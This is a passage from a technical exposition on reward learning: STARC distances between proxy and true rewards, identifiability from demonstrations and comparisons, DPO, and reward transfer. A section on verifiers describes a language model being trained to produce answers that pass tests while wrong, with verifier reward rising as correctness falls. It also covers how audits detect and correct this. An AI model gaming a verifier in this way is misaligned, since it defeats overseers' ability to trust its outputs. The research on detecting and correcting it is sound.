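For hackable pairs, the distance also limits the damage. Let J₁ be value under the true reward and J₂ value under the proxy. Suppose training moves from a policy π₁ to a policy π₂ without lowering the proxy value, so that J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁). The true reward then loses J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂), which Skalse and colleagues compare with the range from the worst policy to the best under the true reward. The worst-case loss is the largest share of this range that any such move can lose. They prove that every STARC distance d has two properties:

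- Soundness: there is a constant U such that the worst-case loss is at most U · d.
- Completeness: there is a constant L > 0 such that the worst-case loss is at least L · d.

Completeness also requires two trivial rewards to have distance zero. Both constants depend on the environment and the chosen distance, but not on the rewards. A small distance therefore rules out a large loss, while a large distance means that some change of policy causes one.

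In the two-state example, the worst move under the proxy is from π11 to the policy that always leaves state 1 and leaves state 0 with probability 0.4. The proxy value stays at 3, but the true value falls from 4.5 to 3, a loss of 37.5% of its range. The proxy's optimal policy, π10, loses no true value, so a measure based only on optimal policies would miss this loss.

The worst-case loss is stricter than hackability because its condition on the proxy value allows ties. A trivial proxy gives every policy the same value, so a move from the best policy to the worst under the true reward satisfies the condition. The worst-case loss is therefore 100%, even though a trivial proxy is unhackable with every reward. This is why the STARC distance between a trivial proxy and a non-trivial reward is positive.

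### Why the bounds hold

The upper bound follows in three steps. First, if two standardised rewards differ by at most e in every entry, the values they give to any policy differ by at most e/(1 − γ). Second, if two value functions differ by at most u on each of two policies, and switching from one policy to the other doesn't lower the second function, then the switch lowers the first by at most 2u. The loss under the standardised true reward is therefore at most 2e/(1 − γ). Third, multiplying by the size of c(R₁) converts this loss back to the original scale, and that size is at most a constant times the range of true values.

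The last step fails for EPIC because its canonical form can be large even when the range is tiny. In STARC, the canonical form c(R₁) can be large only if the range is large too.

For the lower bound, Skalse and colleagues use the fact that the polytope contains a ball. They cut through its centre in the plane that contains the directions of both rewards, which gives a disc. One diameter of this disc joins two policies with the same proxy value. If the rewards point in different directions, the true value changes along that diameter, so moving one way along it causes a loss. For any move that leaves the proxy value unchanged and stays in this plane, with θ at most 90°, the size of the change in true value is

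length of c(R₁) × length of the move × sin θ,

where c is the minimal L2 canonicalisation. The worst move in the two-state example changes the visit counts by (0.75, 0, 0.75, −1.5), a vector of length 1.84. The formula gives 2.17 × 1.84 × 0.377 = 1.5, the loss found above.

Any two distances with both properties are bilipschitz equivalent, meaning that each is at most a constant multiple of the other. Let d₁ and d₂ be two such distances. The worst-case loss is at least L₁ · d₁ and at most U₂ · d₂, so d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂. Swapping the two gives a bound in the other direction. Skalse and colleagues conclude that STARC is essentially a complete answer to how to measure the distance between rewards.

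### What the constants hide

That conclusion holds only up to the constants, and the theorems give no values for them. We can't tell from a distance of 0.19 alone whether the possible loss is 5% or 95%. In the two-state example, tracing the constants through the proof for the minimal version gives U ≈ 4.5, so the worst-case loss is at most 86% of the range. The largest disc inside the kite of visit counts gives a lower bound of 29%. The actual worst case is 37.5%, much nearer the lower bound. The upper bound exceeds 100% for distances above about 0.22, so it rules nothing out there.

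The following table compares several rewards with the true reward, using the minimal version.

| Reward | Angle | Distance | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 5, −2, 0), the true reward after shaping | 0° | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 3, 2, 1.999) | 0.02° | 0.0002 | 0.04% |
| (0, 3, 2, 3) | 20° | 0.17 | 33% |
| (0, 3, 2, 1), the proxy | 22° | 0.19 | 37.5% |
| any trivial reward | none | 0.50 | 100% |
| (−1, 0, 0, −5) | 88° | 0.69 | 97.5% |
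| (0, −3, −2, −2), the negative | 180° | 1 | 100% |

The second row shows the advantage of a distance over a yes-or-no test for hackability. The reward (0, 3, 2, 1.999) is hackable, but its distance and worst-case loss are both a thousand times smaller than the proxy's. However, the distances don't always rank rewards by worst-case loss. A trivial reward has a smaller distance than (−1, 0, 0, −5) but a slightly larger worst-case loss.

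The third and fourth rows show why a STARC distance is the wrong measure for someone who expects to find the exact optimum. The reward (0, 3, 2, 3) is closer to the true reward than the proxy is, but only the proxy has the right optimal policy. The distance reflects the worst-case loss over all policies that training might pass through.

Two STARC distances can also rank the same two proxies differently. The minimal version puts (0, 3, 2, 1.15) at 0.164 from the true reward and (0, 3, 2, 3) at 0.171, while VAL with the random policy puts them at 0.168 and 0.163. The proxies' worst-case losses are 32% and 33%, so the choice between them matters little here, but small differences in distance don't reliably show which proxy is better.

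In a small environment with known transition probabilities, one can avoid the constants by computing the worst-case loss with linear programming. This works because the flow equations for the two policies' visit counts, the condition on the proxy value, and the loss in true value are all linear. STARC is more useful when the linear program is too large to solve or when a proof needs a formula.

### Tests in random environments

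Skalse and colleagues tested how well 223 measures track the loss in randomly generated environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They built the measures by combining six treatments of shaping and redistribution with different ways to normalise and to measure distance. They let each action lead to only a few states, because the choice of action would hardly matter if the transition probabilities were nearly uniform.

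They generated pairs of random rewards and compared the first reward of each pair with 16 rewards on the way to the second. Without these intermediate rewards, the two rewards in almost every comparison would have been nearly at right angles. This gave 49,152 comparisons. For each, they calculated the share of the range lost by following the optimal policy of the other reward, and averaged the losses in the two directions. The test therefore measured the loss between optimal policies, not the worst-case loss in the theorems.

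| Treatment | Correlation with the loss, L2 norms | Correlation, L1 to normalise and weighted L1 to measure |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.618 | 0.515 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.819 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.873 |

The weighted norm weights each transition by its probability, so impossible transitions have no effect. VAL also gives 0.873 with the ordinary L1 norm. With the L2 norms that EPIC and DARD originally used, VAL is clearly better than both. With the norms in the last column, DARD comes close to VAL, and its 0.861 is higher than VAL's 0.856 with L2. Part of the original gap therefore comes from the norms rather than from canonicalisation. Nyanhongo and colleagues call the improvement over EPIC and DARD marginal, which is fair for DARD with its best norms but not for the original versions.

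The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a variant of VAL that shapes the reward but doesn't average it over next states. This variant isn't a STARC distance, because it doesn't remove redistribution. It did well only with weighted norms, which may have much the same effect as removing redistribution.

VAL's clearest advantage is that it depends less on the choice of norms. Its correlations ranged from 0.707 to 0.873 over all 36 combinations that included normalisation, while those of EPIC's canonical form ranged from 0.052 to 0.830. Normalisation was essential. Without it, no version of VAL exceeded 0.171, whereas L2 normalisation alone reached 0.618. The test left out the minimal canonicalisation, which has the tightest bounds, because it took too long to compute.

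### Estimates in a continuous environment

For larger environments, Skalse and colleagues suggest estimating VAL from samples. They train a neural network to learn V for a fixed policy, then average over random transitions, which requires a simulator but not the transition probabilities. They tried this on Reacher, a simulated robot arm whose state consists of 11 continuous numbers. The true reward penalises large actions and distance from a target. The STARC distances here run from 0 to 2 because the researchers didn't halve them.

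| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance | Exact distance |
|---|---|---|
| the true reward after random shaping | 0.90 | 0 |
| with a second, less important target | 1.26 | unknown |
| random | 1.38 | about 1.41 if at right angles |
| negative | 1.71 | 2 |

The order is as expected, but the shaped reward should be at distance 0. Skalse and colleagues attribute the error to noise. The network's estimates of V are imperfect, and its errors differ between the two rewards. The distance adds up the sizes of all discrepancies, so opposite errors cannot cancel, and any noise pushes the distance between equivalent rewards above zero.

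At the other end of the scale, noise lowers the distance of the negative reward from 2 to 1.71. After normalisation, independent errors make any two rewards look closer to orthogonal. A distance of 0.90 corresponds to a correlation of 0.60 between the two canonical rewards, when the correlation should be 1. If the errors are independent and equally large, noise makes up about 40% of the squared size of each estimate.

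Skalse and colleagues don't consider this a fundamental problem for ranking rewards. But the reward with a second target, which adds a penalty of only a fifth of the distance to that target, scored closer to the random reward than to the shaped one. Nobody could use these numbers to decide whether a proxy is safe enough. A team could at least measure the noise by shaping a known reward at random and checking how far the estimate is from zero.

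### Limits and later uses

The theorems assume finitely many states and actions. Both proofs use the fact that all norms are equivalent up to constant factors, which is true only in finite-dimensional spaces. One can divide a continuous environment into ever finer cells and apply the theorems to each version, but the proofs don't rule out the constants getting worse as the cells shrink.

A STARC distance is also specific to one set of transition probabilities and one discount factor. The earlier reward (−1.2, −9, 12.8, 2) is the true reward shaped for γ = 0.9. Its distance from the true reward is 0 if the discount factor is 0.9, but 0.81 if it is 0.5. Skalse and colleagues mention similar distances that don't depend on the transition probabilities but have weaker guarantees.

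Skalse and Abate nevertheless prefer STARC to EPIC for theoretical work on learning rewards from behaviour. Redistribution alone can turn any reward into two rewards whose EPIC distance is arbitrarily close to 1. The usual models of how a person's reward determines their behaviour predict the same behaviour for both. Even with the right model and unlimited data, a learner could therefore end up with a reward that ranks every policy correctly but is almost as far as possible from the true reward in EPIC distance. With the STARC distance, Skalse and Abate could prove which errors in a model of the person are harmless and which are serious.

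The greatest practical obstacle is that calculating the distance requires the true reward, and a designer who could write that down wouldn't need a proxy. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends such distances for offline evaluation when a dataset contains the true rewards. Researchers can test a learning method on problems with known rewards and then use it on other problems, but the measured distance doesn't apply to those new problems.

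One can compare two learned rewards without knowing the true reward. If they are 0.4 apart, then by the triangle inequality at least one is at least 0.2 from the true reward. A small distance between them does not show that either is close to the true reward, since both may share the same error.

*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) reports STARC scores that compare rewards reconstructed from language models trained to avoid toxic text with the known reward used in that training. However, the score is a squared error after fitting a scale and a constant, not one of the distances that Skalse and colleagues defined. Even when a model gives just one answer to each prompt, this error can be above zero for two rewards that differ only by a separate constant for each prompt, although such constants never change which answers are better. The theorems on worst-case loss therefore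 don't apply to these scores.

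## What demonstrations, comparisons and verifiers reveal about a reward

A designer who cannot write down the true reward can try to infer it from data. In inverse reinforcement learning, an expert demonstrates the task and an algorithm looks for a reward that would make the expert's behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition. It gives every policy a value of zero, which makes every policy optimal, so more demonstrations cannot rule it out.

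Ng and Russell therefore added a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) describes the rule as picking the reward under which the demonstrated policy beats the next-best alternative by the largest margin. This excludes the zero reward, but it cannot add information that the demonstrations lack.

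In the two-state example, suppose the expert follows π10, the best policy under the true reward (0, 3, 2, 2), and the learner considers only rewards between −1 and 1. The reward (−1, 1, 1, −1) then gives the widest margin. Under this reward, staying instead of moving lowers the value by the same amount in both states, whereas under the true reward it lowers the value eight times as much in state 0 as in state 1. The learned reward gives π00 a value of −1 and π01 a value of −2, which reverses their true order. The learned and true rewards are therefore a hackable pair, even if only deterministic policies are considered.

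### Grouping rewards by the data they produce

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues treat a data source as a function f that turns the true reward into data. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), the two rewards produce the same data, so no amount of it can distinguish them. All rewards that produce the same data form a group. With unlimited data, a sound learning algorithm finds some reward in the true reward's group, and the algorithm's inductive bias alone determines which one.

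A use of the learned reward sorts rewards into groups as well. If g(R) is the set of optimal policies under R, for instance, two rewards with the same optimal policies are interchangeable for anyone who only wants an optimal policy. The data suffice for a use exactly when

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂),

so that each group of the data source lies inside a single group of the use.

For hackability, the relevant use of a reward is ranking all policies. If the data determine the policy ordering, any reward that fits them is equivalent to the true reward, and so unhackable with respect to it over all policies. If the data leave the ordering open, Theorem 1 implies that some non-trivial reward that fits them perfectly may still be hackable.

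The table shows what remains undetermined about a reward even with unlimited data in one fixed environment. A fragment is a finite stretch of a possible trajectory, while a whole trajectory begins in a starting state and never ends. A lottery is a probability distribution over whole trajectories. The middle column comes from Skalse and colleagues, simplified by assuming that every state is reachable. The last column applies the theorem that only scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution preserve the policy ordering.

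| Data | What remains open | Do the data fix the policy ordering? |
|---|---|---|
| optimal demonstrations that use every optimal action in every state | all optimality-preserving transformations | no |
| Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy demonstrations | shaping and redistribution | yes |
| noisy comparisons of fragments | rewards on impossible transitions | yes |
| noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | the same, and shaping with equal potentials in all starting states | yes |
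| noiseless comparisons of fragments | at least scaling and rewards on impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that keeps zero at zero and the rewards in the same order | in some environments |
| noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | at least scaling, shaping with equal potentials in all starting states, and rewards on impossible transitions; the full list is unknown | not in general |
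| choices between lotteries | scaling, shaping with equal potentials in all starting states, and rewards on impossible transitions | yes |

The first row assumes that the expert takes every optimal action with positive probability. This excludes the zero reward, since an expert with that reward would have to use every action in every state. Recorded demonstrations add further ambiguity about the reward, because an optimal expert may never enter some states. The rewards in those states can vary widely, as long as they don't make it worthwhile for the expert to go there.

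A quantity computed from another leaves at least as much about the reward undetermined as the original does. A policy's action values, which are the expected returns from each state after each possible first action, determine the reward only up to redistribution across next states. A method that learns only these values, or anything calculated from them, therefore cannot determine how the reward depends on the next state.

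Two sources complement each other if each distinguishes some rewards that the other cannot. Action values rule out shaping but not redistribution. The exact returns of whole trajectories rule out redistribution between possible transitions, but not shaping whose potential is zero in all starting states. Together they determine the reward on every transition except impossible ones. Skalse and colleagues caution that most sources leave similar ambiguities, so combining them within one environment often adds little.

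### What an expert's mistakes reveal

In the two-state example, an optimal expert always switches states. This shows that staying is a mistake in both states, but not how bad either mistake is. An expert who sometimes errs can reveal more, if worse mistakes are rarer than minor ones.

In state s, a Boltzmann-rational expert chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(βA(s, a)). Here A(s, a) is the advantage of taking a once and then acting optimally, compared with acting optimally throughout. It is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. A larger β means fewer mistakes.

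Under the true reward, staying once costs 8/3 in state 0 and 1/3 in state 1. With β = 1, the expert therefore stays 6.5% of the time in state 0 and 41.7% of the time in state 1. To recover the costs, a learner divides the probability of each action by that of the best action in the same state and takes the logarithm:

A(s, a) = (1/β) · ln(π(a | s) / π(best action | s)).

For state 0 this gives ln(0.065/0.935) ≈ −2.67, and for state 1 it gives ln(0.417/0.583) ≈ −0.33. The reward (−8/3, 0, 0, −1/3) is the true reward after shaping, so it ranks every policy correctly. Without β, the learner cannot recover the scale of the costs, but it can still recover their ratio of 8 to 1, which determines the ordering.

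A maximum-entropy expert maximises expected return plus a bonus for randomness at every step, so it considers future bonuses when choosing an action. With the same reward and a bonus of weight 1, this expert stays 5.4% of the time in state 0 and 46.4% in state 1. These percentages differ from the Boltzmann-rational ones, but they also can't show whether the reward has been changed by shaping or redistribution.

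Economists arrived at this model separately. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the maximum-entropy model is equivalent to dynamic discrete choice, in which a person maximises reward plus a random private influence on each option. The two models predict the same behaviour if these influences follow a Gumbel distribution, which is shaped like a lopsided bell. Observation alone therefore cannot show whether an expert likes variety or has reasons that the observer can't see. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with proving that such behaviour determines a reward only up to shaping, and Cao and co-authors (2021) with the machine-learning version of the proof.

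Economists usually close the gap by setting the reward of one action in each state in advance. In Rust's classic study of bus engines, that action is replacing the engine, and its cost is part of the model rather than something to estimate. Let a* be this action in state s, and let V(s) be the expected return from s including the bonuses. With a bonus of weight 1, the maximum-entropy model implies

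V(s) = r(s, a*) + γ · E[V(s′)] − ln π(a* | s),

where s′ is the state that follows a*. Everything on the right except V is known, and because γ is below 1 the equation has exactly one solution. The rewards of all other actions then follow from their probabilities.

Suppose a researcher observes the maximum-entropy expert in the two-state example and knows that action 0 earns 0 in state 0 and 2 in state 1. For state 0, the equation becomes V(0) = 0.5 V(0) − ln 0.0544, so V(0) is 5.82. For state 1, it gives V(1) = 2 + 2.91 + 0.62, or about 5.54. From these values, the researcher recovers the correct rewards for action 1, which are 3 in state 0 and 2 in state 1.

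If the researcher instead sets action 0 to zero in both states, the same calculation gives the reward (0, 4, 0, 1). Three of its four entries match the true reward only roughly in size, if at all, yet it ranks all policies correctly because it is the true reward shaped with Φ = (0, 2). This is why Kang calls the assumption a normalisation and not a restriction. Within this environment, a wrong guess changes the numbers but not the ranking of policies.

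### Continuous states and simpler rewards

Skalse and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, while Kang allows continuous states but only finitely many actions. Most robots meet neither condition, because their joint angles and the forces of their motors both vary continuously. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the theorem on maximum-entropy experts to very general spaces, with a fixed number of steps T and a reward that may change from step to step. They prove that adding a term h to the reward leaves the distribution of trajectories unchanged exactly when

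hₜ(s, a) = ψₜ(s) − E[ψₜ₊₁(s′)]

for some functions ψₜ of the state, with ψ equal to zero after the last step, except on state-action pairs that occur with probability zero. This is shaping with the potential −ψ, averaged over next states.

The harder direction starts from two rewards, r and r + h, that lead to the same behaviour. The logarithm of an action's probability density is proportional to the action's value minus the state's value. The densities are equal, so this difference is the same under both rewards. Solving for h gives the formula, where ψ is the difference between the two optimal value functions.

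The exception is needed because a continuous variable takes any single exact value with probability zero, so changing the reward at one exact joint angle, for example, has no effect on behaviour. The bonus for randomness ensures that the same events have probability zero under every reward, so a learner can work out which parts of the true reward it can't learn without knowing that reward.

When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, fewer errors go undetected, because a shaping term must be a combination of those features. In the earlier example with a bonus for arriving in state 0 and a weight for acting from state 0, the weights 5 and −10 together were a shaping term. Demonstrations therefore can't distinguish two pairs of weights that differ by a multiple of (1, −2), but they can detect a change in just one weight. In their own setting, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that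 the undetectable directions are the same whatever the true weights are. They also prove an upper bound on the squared error in the remaining directions that shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations. More demonstrations don't reduce the error in the undetectable directions.

Demonstrations leave much more of a reward undetermined when it may change over time. Shehab and colleagues study this case for maximum-entropy experts. They use a result from Cao and co-authors that exactly one reward fits the expert's policy for each choice of state values. Their grid has 25 cells, five actions and 50 steps, so the reward consists of 6,250 numbers, and 1,250 state values can be chosen freely.

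They choose among these rewards by preferring simple ones. One method looks for the reward that changes the fewest times. It starts at the last step and works backwards to find the longest stretch of behaviour that one unchanging reward could explain. It then repeats the search from the step just before that stretch, and continues until it reaches the beginning. The paper proves that this method minimises the number of changes and runs in polynomial time.

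The test rewards changed five times. Given the expert's exact policy, the method found all five changes at the right times, and it did the same with 8 million demonstrated trajectories. With 1 million it found 3.5 changes on average, and with 200,000 only 1.1. These are large numbers of trajectories for such a small grid. When data are scarce, the method returns a simple reward because little evidence contradicts it, so a simple result doesn't show that the true reward is simple.

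The second method assumes that the reward at every step combines a few unknown features. It arranges the rewards in a table with one column per step and fits a low-rank table using a standard convex approximation. On a task with two features, a home and a water source, it recovered both, but the researchers first had to align the recovered features with the true ones because many sets of features describe the same rewards. Neither method proves that the reward it selects is the true one. Both make up for missing data by assuming that the reward is simple, which is reasonable only where there is independent evidence for it.

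### Why noise can make comparisons more informative

People often find it easier to judge behaviour than to demonstrate it. The usual model of such judgements assumes that a labeller who sees two fragments with returns G₁ and G₂ prefers the second with probability

exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)).

The labeller almost always picks the better fragment when the returns are far apart, and chooses nearly at random when they are close. The log-odds of choosing the second fragment over the first are β(G₂ − G₁), so with unlimited data and a known β, the frequencies of the answers determine the exact difference in return.

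If labellers can also compare a single transition with an empty fragment, which has a return of zero, the difference in return is the transition's reward. In the two-state example with β = 1, a labeller would prefer moving from state 0 to state 1 over the empty fragment 95.3% of the time. The log-odds of 95.3% are 3, so the reward for that move is 3. These comparisons determine every reward except those on impossible transitions.

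It is hard to imagine how a person would compare a movement with nothing. If both fragments always have the same length, adding a constant to every reward shifts both returns equally, so the answers don't reveal the constant. Comparisons of whole trajectories don't reveal it in the two-state example either. Shaping lowers a trajectory's return by the potential of its first state. Since both states are starting states, the comparisons can detect shaping unless the two potentials are equal.

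A labeller who never makes a mistake reveals only which return is higher, not by how much. In the earlier example of movement along a line, staying put is the safe option and earns 0.4, while an even gamble between 0 and 1 averages 0.5. Error-free comparisons show only that the safe option's return lies between the gamble's two possible returns. A reward of 0.6 for the safe option would fit the same comparisons but make it better than the gamble, so the comparisons are not enough to find the optimal policy in this environment.

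When the labeller's choices are noisy, with β = 1, the two rewards predict different data. The labeller prefers the gamble's good result to the safe one 64.6% of the time if the safe reward is 0.4, and 59.9% of the time if it is 0.6. The proportion of apparent mistakes measures how close the two returns are.

This advantage depends on the exact form of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues stress. If labellers pressed the wrong button 10% of the time, however large the difference, they would choose the better result in 90% of cases under either reward. Their mistakes would add no information beyond what faultless answers provide. Even with the right kind of noise, distinguishing 64.6% from 59.9% with a 5% error rate either way takes about 1,150 judgements of the same pair. Datasets rarely contain that many, so learners have to pool evidence from many different pairs.

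Noiseless comparisons can do better in environments where returns add up over several steps. In the two-state example, three ties determine the reward up to scale:

- staying in state 0 is as good as an empty fragment, so its reward is 0;
- moving from state 1 to state 0 is as good as staying in state 1;
- moving from state 0 to state 1 is as good as staying in state 1 for two steps, so its reward is 1.5 times that of staying in state 1.

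Every reward that fits has the form (0, 1.5c, c, c) with c > 0, and c = 2 gives the true reward. This explains why the table gives only limits for noiseless comparisons of fragments. Skalse and colleagues prove that some environments reach each limit.

Lotteries provide the missing information without any noise. Suppose a labeller is indifferent between the safe option and a lottery with a 40% chance of the gamble's good result and a 60% chance of its bad one. The value of the safe option is then 40% of the way from the value of the bad result to that of the good one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used such choices to define utility up to a positive factor and an added constant. For rewards, this factor and constant become scaling and shaping with equal potentials in all starting states. The method also makes a strong assumption about labellers, that they can judge probabilities consistently.

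### Comparing answers to the same prompt

A language model answering a prompt is a simple case of the same problem. The prompt is the state, the complete answer is the action, and the run then ends. Labellers compare two answers, y₁ and y₂, to the same prompt x, and the usual model of their choices sets the log-odds of preferring y₂ equal to r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁).

A number c(x) added to the reward of every answer to a prompt x cancels in this difference, so comparisons cannot reveal it. This is the only change they cannot reveal. If two rewards predict the same comparison results for every pair of answers, they agree on all differences in reward between answers to x, so they differ by a single constant for that prompt. The constants for different prompts are independent of each other.

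Suppose two answers to an arithmetic question have learned rewards of 2 and 1, and two poems written for another prompt have 7 and 6. These rewards show that the first response in each pair is better than the second by the same amount. They are not evidence that the poems are better than the arithmetic answers, because rewards of 102 and 101 for the arithmetic answers would fit the comparisons equally well.

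In the table's terms, c(x) is a kind of shaping. The run ends after one step, in a state with potential zero, so shaping subtracts the prompt's potential from each answer's reward. Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories from different starting states would reveal any difference between those states' potentials, but labellers only compare answers to the same prompt.

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes advantage of this. Standard fine-tuning first fits a reward to the comparisons, then trains the model to maximise, for each prompt,

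expected reward − η · (divergence of the model from a reference model).

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the reference model, and η sets the strength of this penalty. The maximum has a known formula, a case of a result by Donsker and Varadhan that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also use:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/η) / Z(x).

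Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = η · ln(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + η · ln Z(x).

Z(x) is very hard to calculate because it involves every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the rewards of two answers to the same prompt are subtracted. The probability of each human judgement then depends only on the probabilities that the model and the reference model assign to the two answers. Rafailov and colleagues therefore train the model directly to predict the judgements, without first fitting a separate reward.

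The formula also shows why the unknown constant does not change the trained policy. Adding c(x) to every reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/η), so the factor cancels. Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and η is 1. The trained model chooses them with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27 whether their rewards are 2 and 1 or 102 and 101. On average, the constant does not affect training by small steps either, because the probabilities of all answers must add up to 1, which makes the expected gradient of a constant reward zero. The constant can only make individual estimates of the gradient noisier.

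The constants matter when someone uses the scores to compare answers to different prompts. A team that keeps every answer scoring above 5 as training data might keep every poem and discard every sum, although nothing in the comparisons justifies this.

The argument also requires comparisons that connect all the answers to a prompt. If labellers compare A with B and C with D, but never compare answers across the two pairs, each pair has its own unknown constant. Changing one of these constants can change which of the four answers is best. In practice, a reward model ranks answers from different pairs by generalising from similar answers, so that ranking reflects how the model generalises rather than what labellers said.

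### What a verifier's verdicts leave open

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace human judgement with an automatic verifier. It compares an answer with a known solution or runs code on a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 if the answer passes and 0 otherwise. Code can pass all the tests and still fail on inputs the tests don't cover. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) call such answers accepted errors and ask whether the record of a training run can expose them.

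They make the record as complete as possible. It contains every prompt, answer and verdict, and the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients, and lacks only information about correctness from outside the verifier. They also assume the verifier accepts every correct answer, so all rejected answers are wrong and only the accepted ones are in doubt.

Suppose the verifier accepts ten different answers. Any combination of them could be correct, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible assignments of correctness. Training uses only the verdicts, and these are the same under all the assignments, so the record has the same probability distribution under each. Moya and colleagues derive three limits from this:

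- **Detection.** No alarm based on the record can tell whether accepted errors exist. If it goes off in 90% of runs with accepted errors, it also goes off in 90% of otherwise identical runs without them.
- **Identification.** Even someone who knows that there are accepted errors can't reliably find them. For any accepted answer and any method of labelling it, some possible assignment makes the label wrong with probability at least 1/2.
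- **Control.** No correction based on the record can guarantee to make accepted errors rarer without also making correct answers rarer. Exchanging the roles of the correct and incorrect answers leaves the record unchanged but turns a helpful correction into a harmful one.

Suppose the acceptance rate rises from 50% to 70% during training, while the share of errors among accepted answers rises from 10% to 50%. The share of all answers that are correct then falls from 45% to 35%. The record shows only the rise in acceptance, just as it would if every accepted answer were correct. A penalty for moving away from a reference model doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't depend on which accepted answers are correct.

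This gap is more serious than the unknown constant for each prompt, because the constant never changes which policy is better. Two assignments of correctness that fit the verifier's verdicts can rank the same two policies in opposite orders, so the verdicts don't determine the policy ordering even with unlimited data. If the verifier also rejected some correct answers, even more assignments would fit its verdicts.

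The theorems have short proofs because they allow every assignment of correctness that agrees with the verifier's verdicts, including absurd ones that count a plainly wrong answer as correct. A mathematician who reads the answers, or a second model that knows some mathematics, can exclude many of these assignments. The theorems are consistent with such monitors, but they show that a monitor's success must come from knowledge about correctness that the verifier did not supply, and is limited by that knowledge.

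Moya and colleagues obtain this knowledge from audits, which check whether particular accepted answers are correct. Auditing one of the ten answers halves the number of possible assignments from 1,024 to 512. They use the audited answers to correct the direction of training, and prove that the correction makes accepted errors rarer and correct answers more common at the current policy if it is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's tendency to reinforce errors. In their experiment with a language model, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell, and the correction reversed the fall even though they audited only some of the answers.

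## Using a learned reward in a new environment or with a wrong model of the demonstrator

The main reason to infer an expert's reward is to use it where nobody has observed the expert, since copying the expert doesn't require knowing what the expert wants. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from economics. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past sales do not show how people would respond to a lower one. Gillingham and co-authors therefore inferred car owners' preferences under the high tax and calculated what they would do under other taxes.

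Even ideal noisy demonstrations determine a reward function only up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Rewards that differ only in these ways rank policies the same way in the environment where the expert acts, but they can rank them differently if the transition probabilities or the discount factor change.

### How much freedom redistribution leaves

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse and colleagues prove that redistribution alone can make a learned reward useless in a new environment. Let τ₁ be the transition probabilities during learning and τ₂ those during later use. Theorem 4.2 states that for any reward R₁ and any choice of numbers L(s, a), there is a reward R₂ such that

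- under τ₁, R₂ has the same average as R₁ for every state and action;
- under τ₂, R₂ has the average L(s, a) wherever τ₁ and τ₂ differ.

Demonstrations under τ₁ cannot distinguish R₂ from R₁. So if the two environments differ for every state and action, a reward that fits the data perfectly can rank policies in the new environment in any order that a reward can produce.

Suppose an action succeeds with probability 0.8 during learning and 0.5 in the new environment, and its true reward is 3 whether it succeeds or fails. A learned reward of x for success and y for failure fits the data if 0.8x + 0.2y = 3. Its average in the new environment is 0.5x + 0.5y.

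| Reward for success | Reward for failure | Average at 0.8 | Average at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | −21 | 3 | −6 |
| −1 | 19 | 3 | 9 |

Any other average is also possible. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the two conditions are independent linear equations in at least two unknown rewards, and some choice of rewards satisfies both.

The theorem puts no limit on the size of the rewards. If the probability of success falls only from 0.8 to 0.79, an average of −6 requires rewards of 183 and −717. A learner that limits the difference between the two rewards to 10 can be wrong about the new average by at most 0.1. Small changes in the environment are therefore much less dangerous if there is good reason to limit the rewards, but the demonstrations do not provide one.

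The result also requires rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and action, redistribution cannot change anything, but shaping can still do similar damage. In the two-state example, shaping with Φ = (0, −8) turns the true reward (0, 3, 2, 2) into (0, −1, 10, 6), which orders all policies the same way. Now suppose that action 1 in state 0 still earns its reward but no longer moves the system to state 1. Under the true reward, the best policy keeps choosing action 1 in state 0 and always leaves state 1, for a value of 5.5. Under the shaped reward, action 1 in state 0 gives −1, and the larger rewards in state 1 no longer make up for it. The best policy under the shaped reward therefore chooses action 0 in state 0 and never leaves state 1. Its true value is 2, while the true values of all policies range from 1 to 5.5.

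A new starting distribution does no such harm, as Skalse and Abate point out.

### Observing the same reward in several environments

After the action breaks, an expert with the true reward would usually choose action 1 in state 0, while one with the reward (0, −1, 10, 6) would usually choose action 0. Observing the expert both before and after the break therefore distinguishes two rewards that can't be told apart by observing it only in the original environment.

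Cao, Cohen and Szpruch study this idea in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), for maximum-entropy experts. Demonstrations under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping. Let p and q be the two sets of transition probabilities and γ and γ̃ the discount factors. The reward remains ambiguous if some potentials Φ and Ψ that are not constant satisfy

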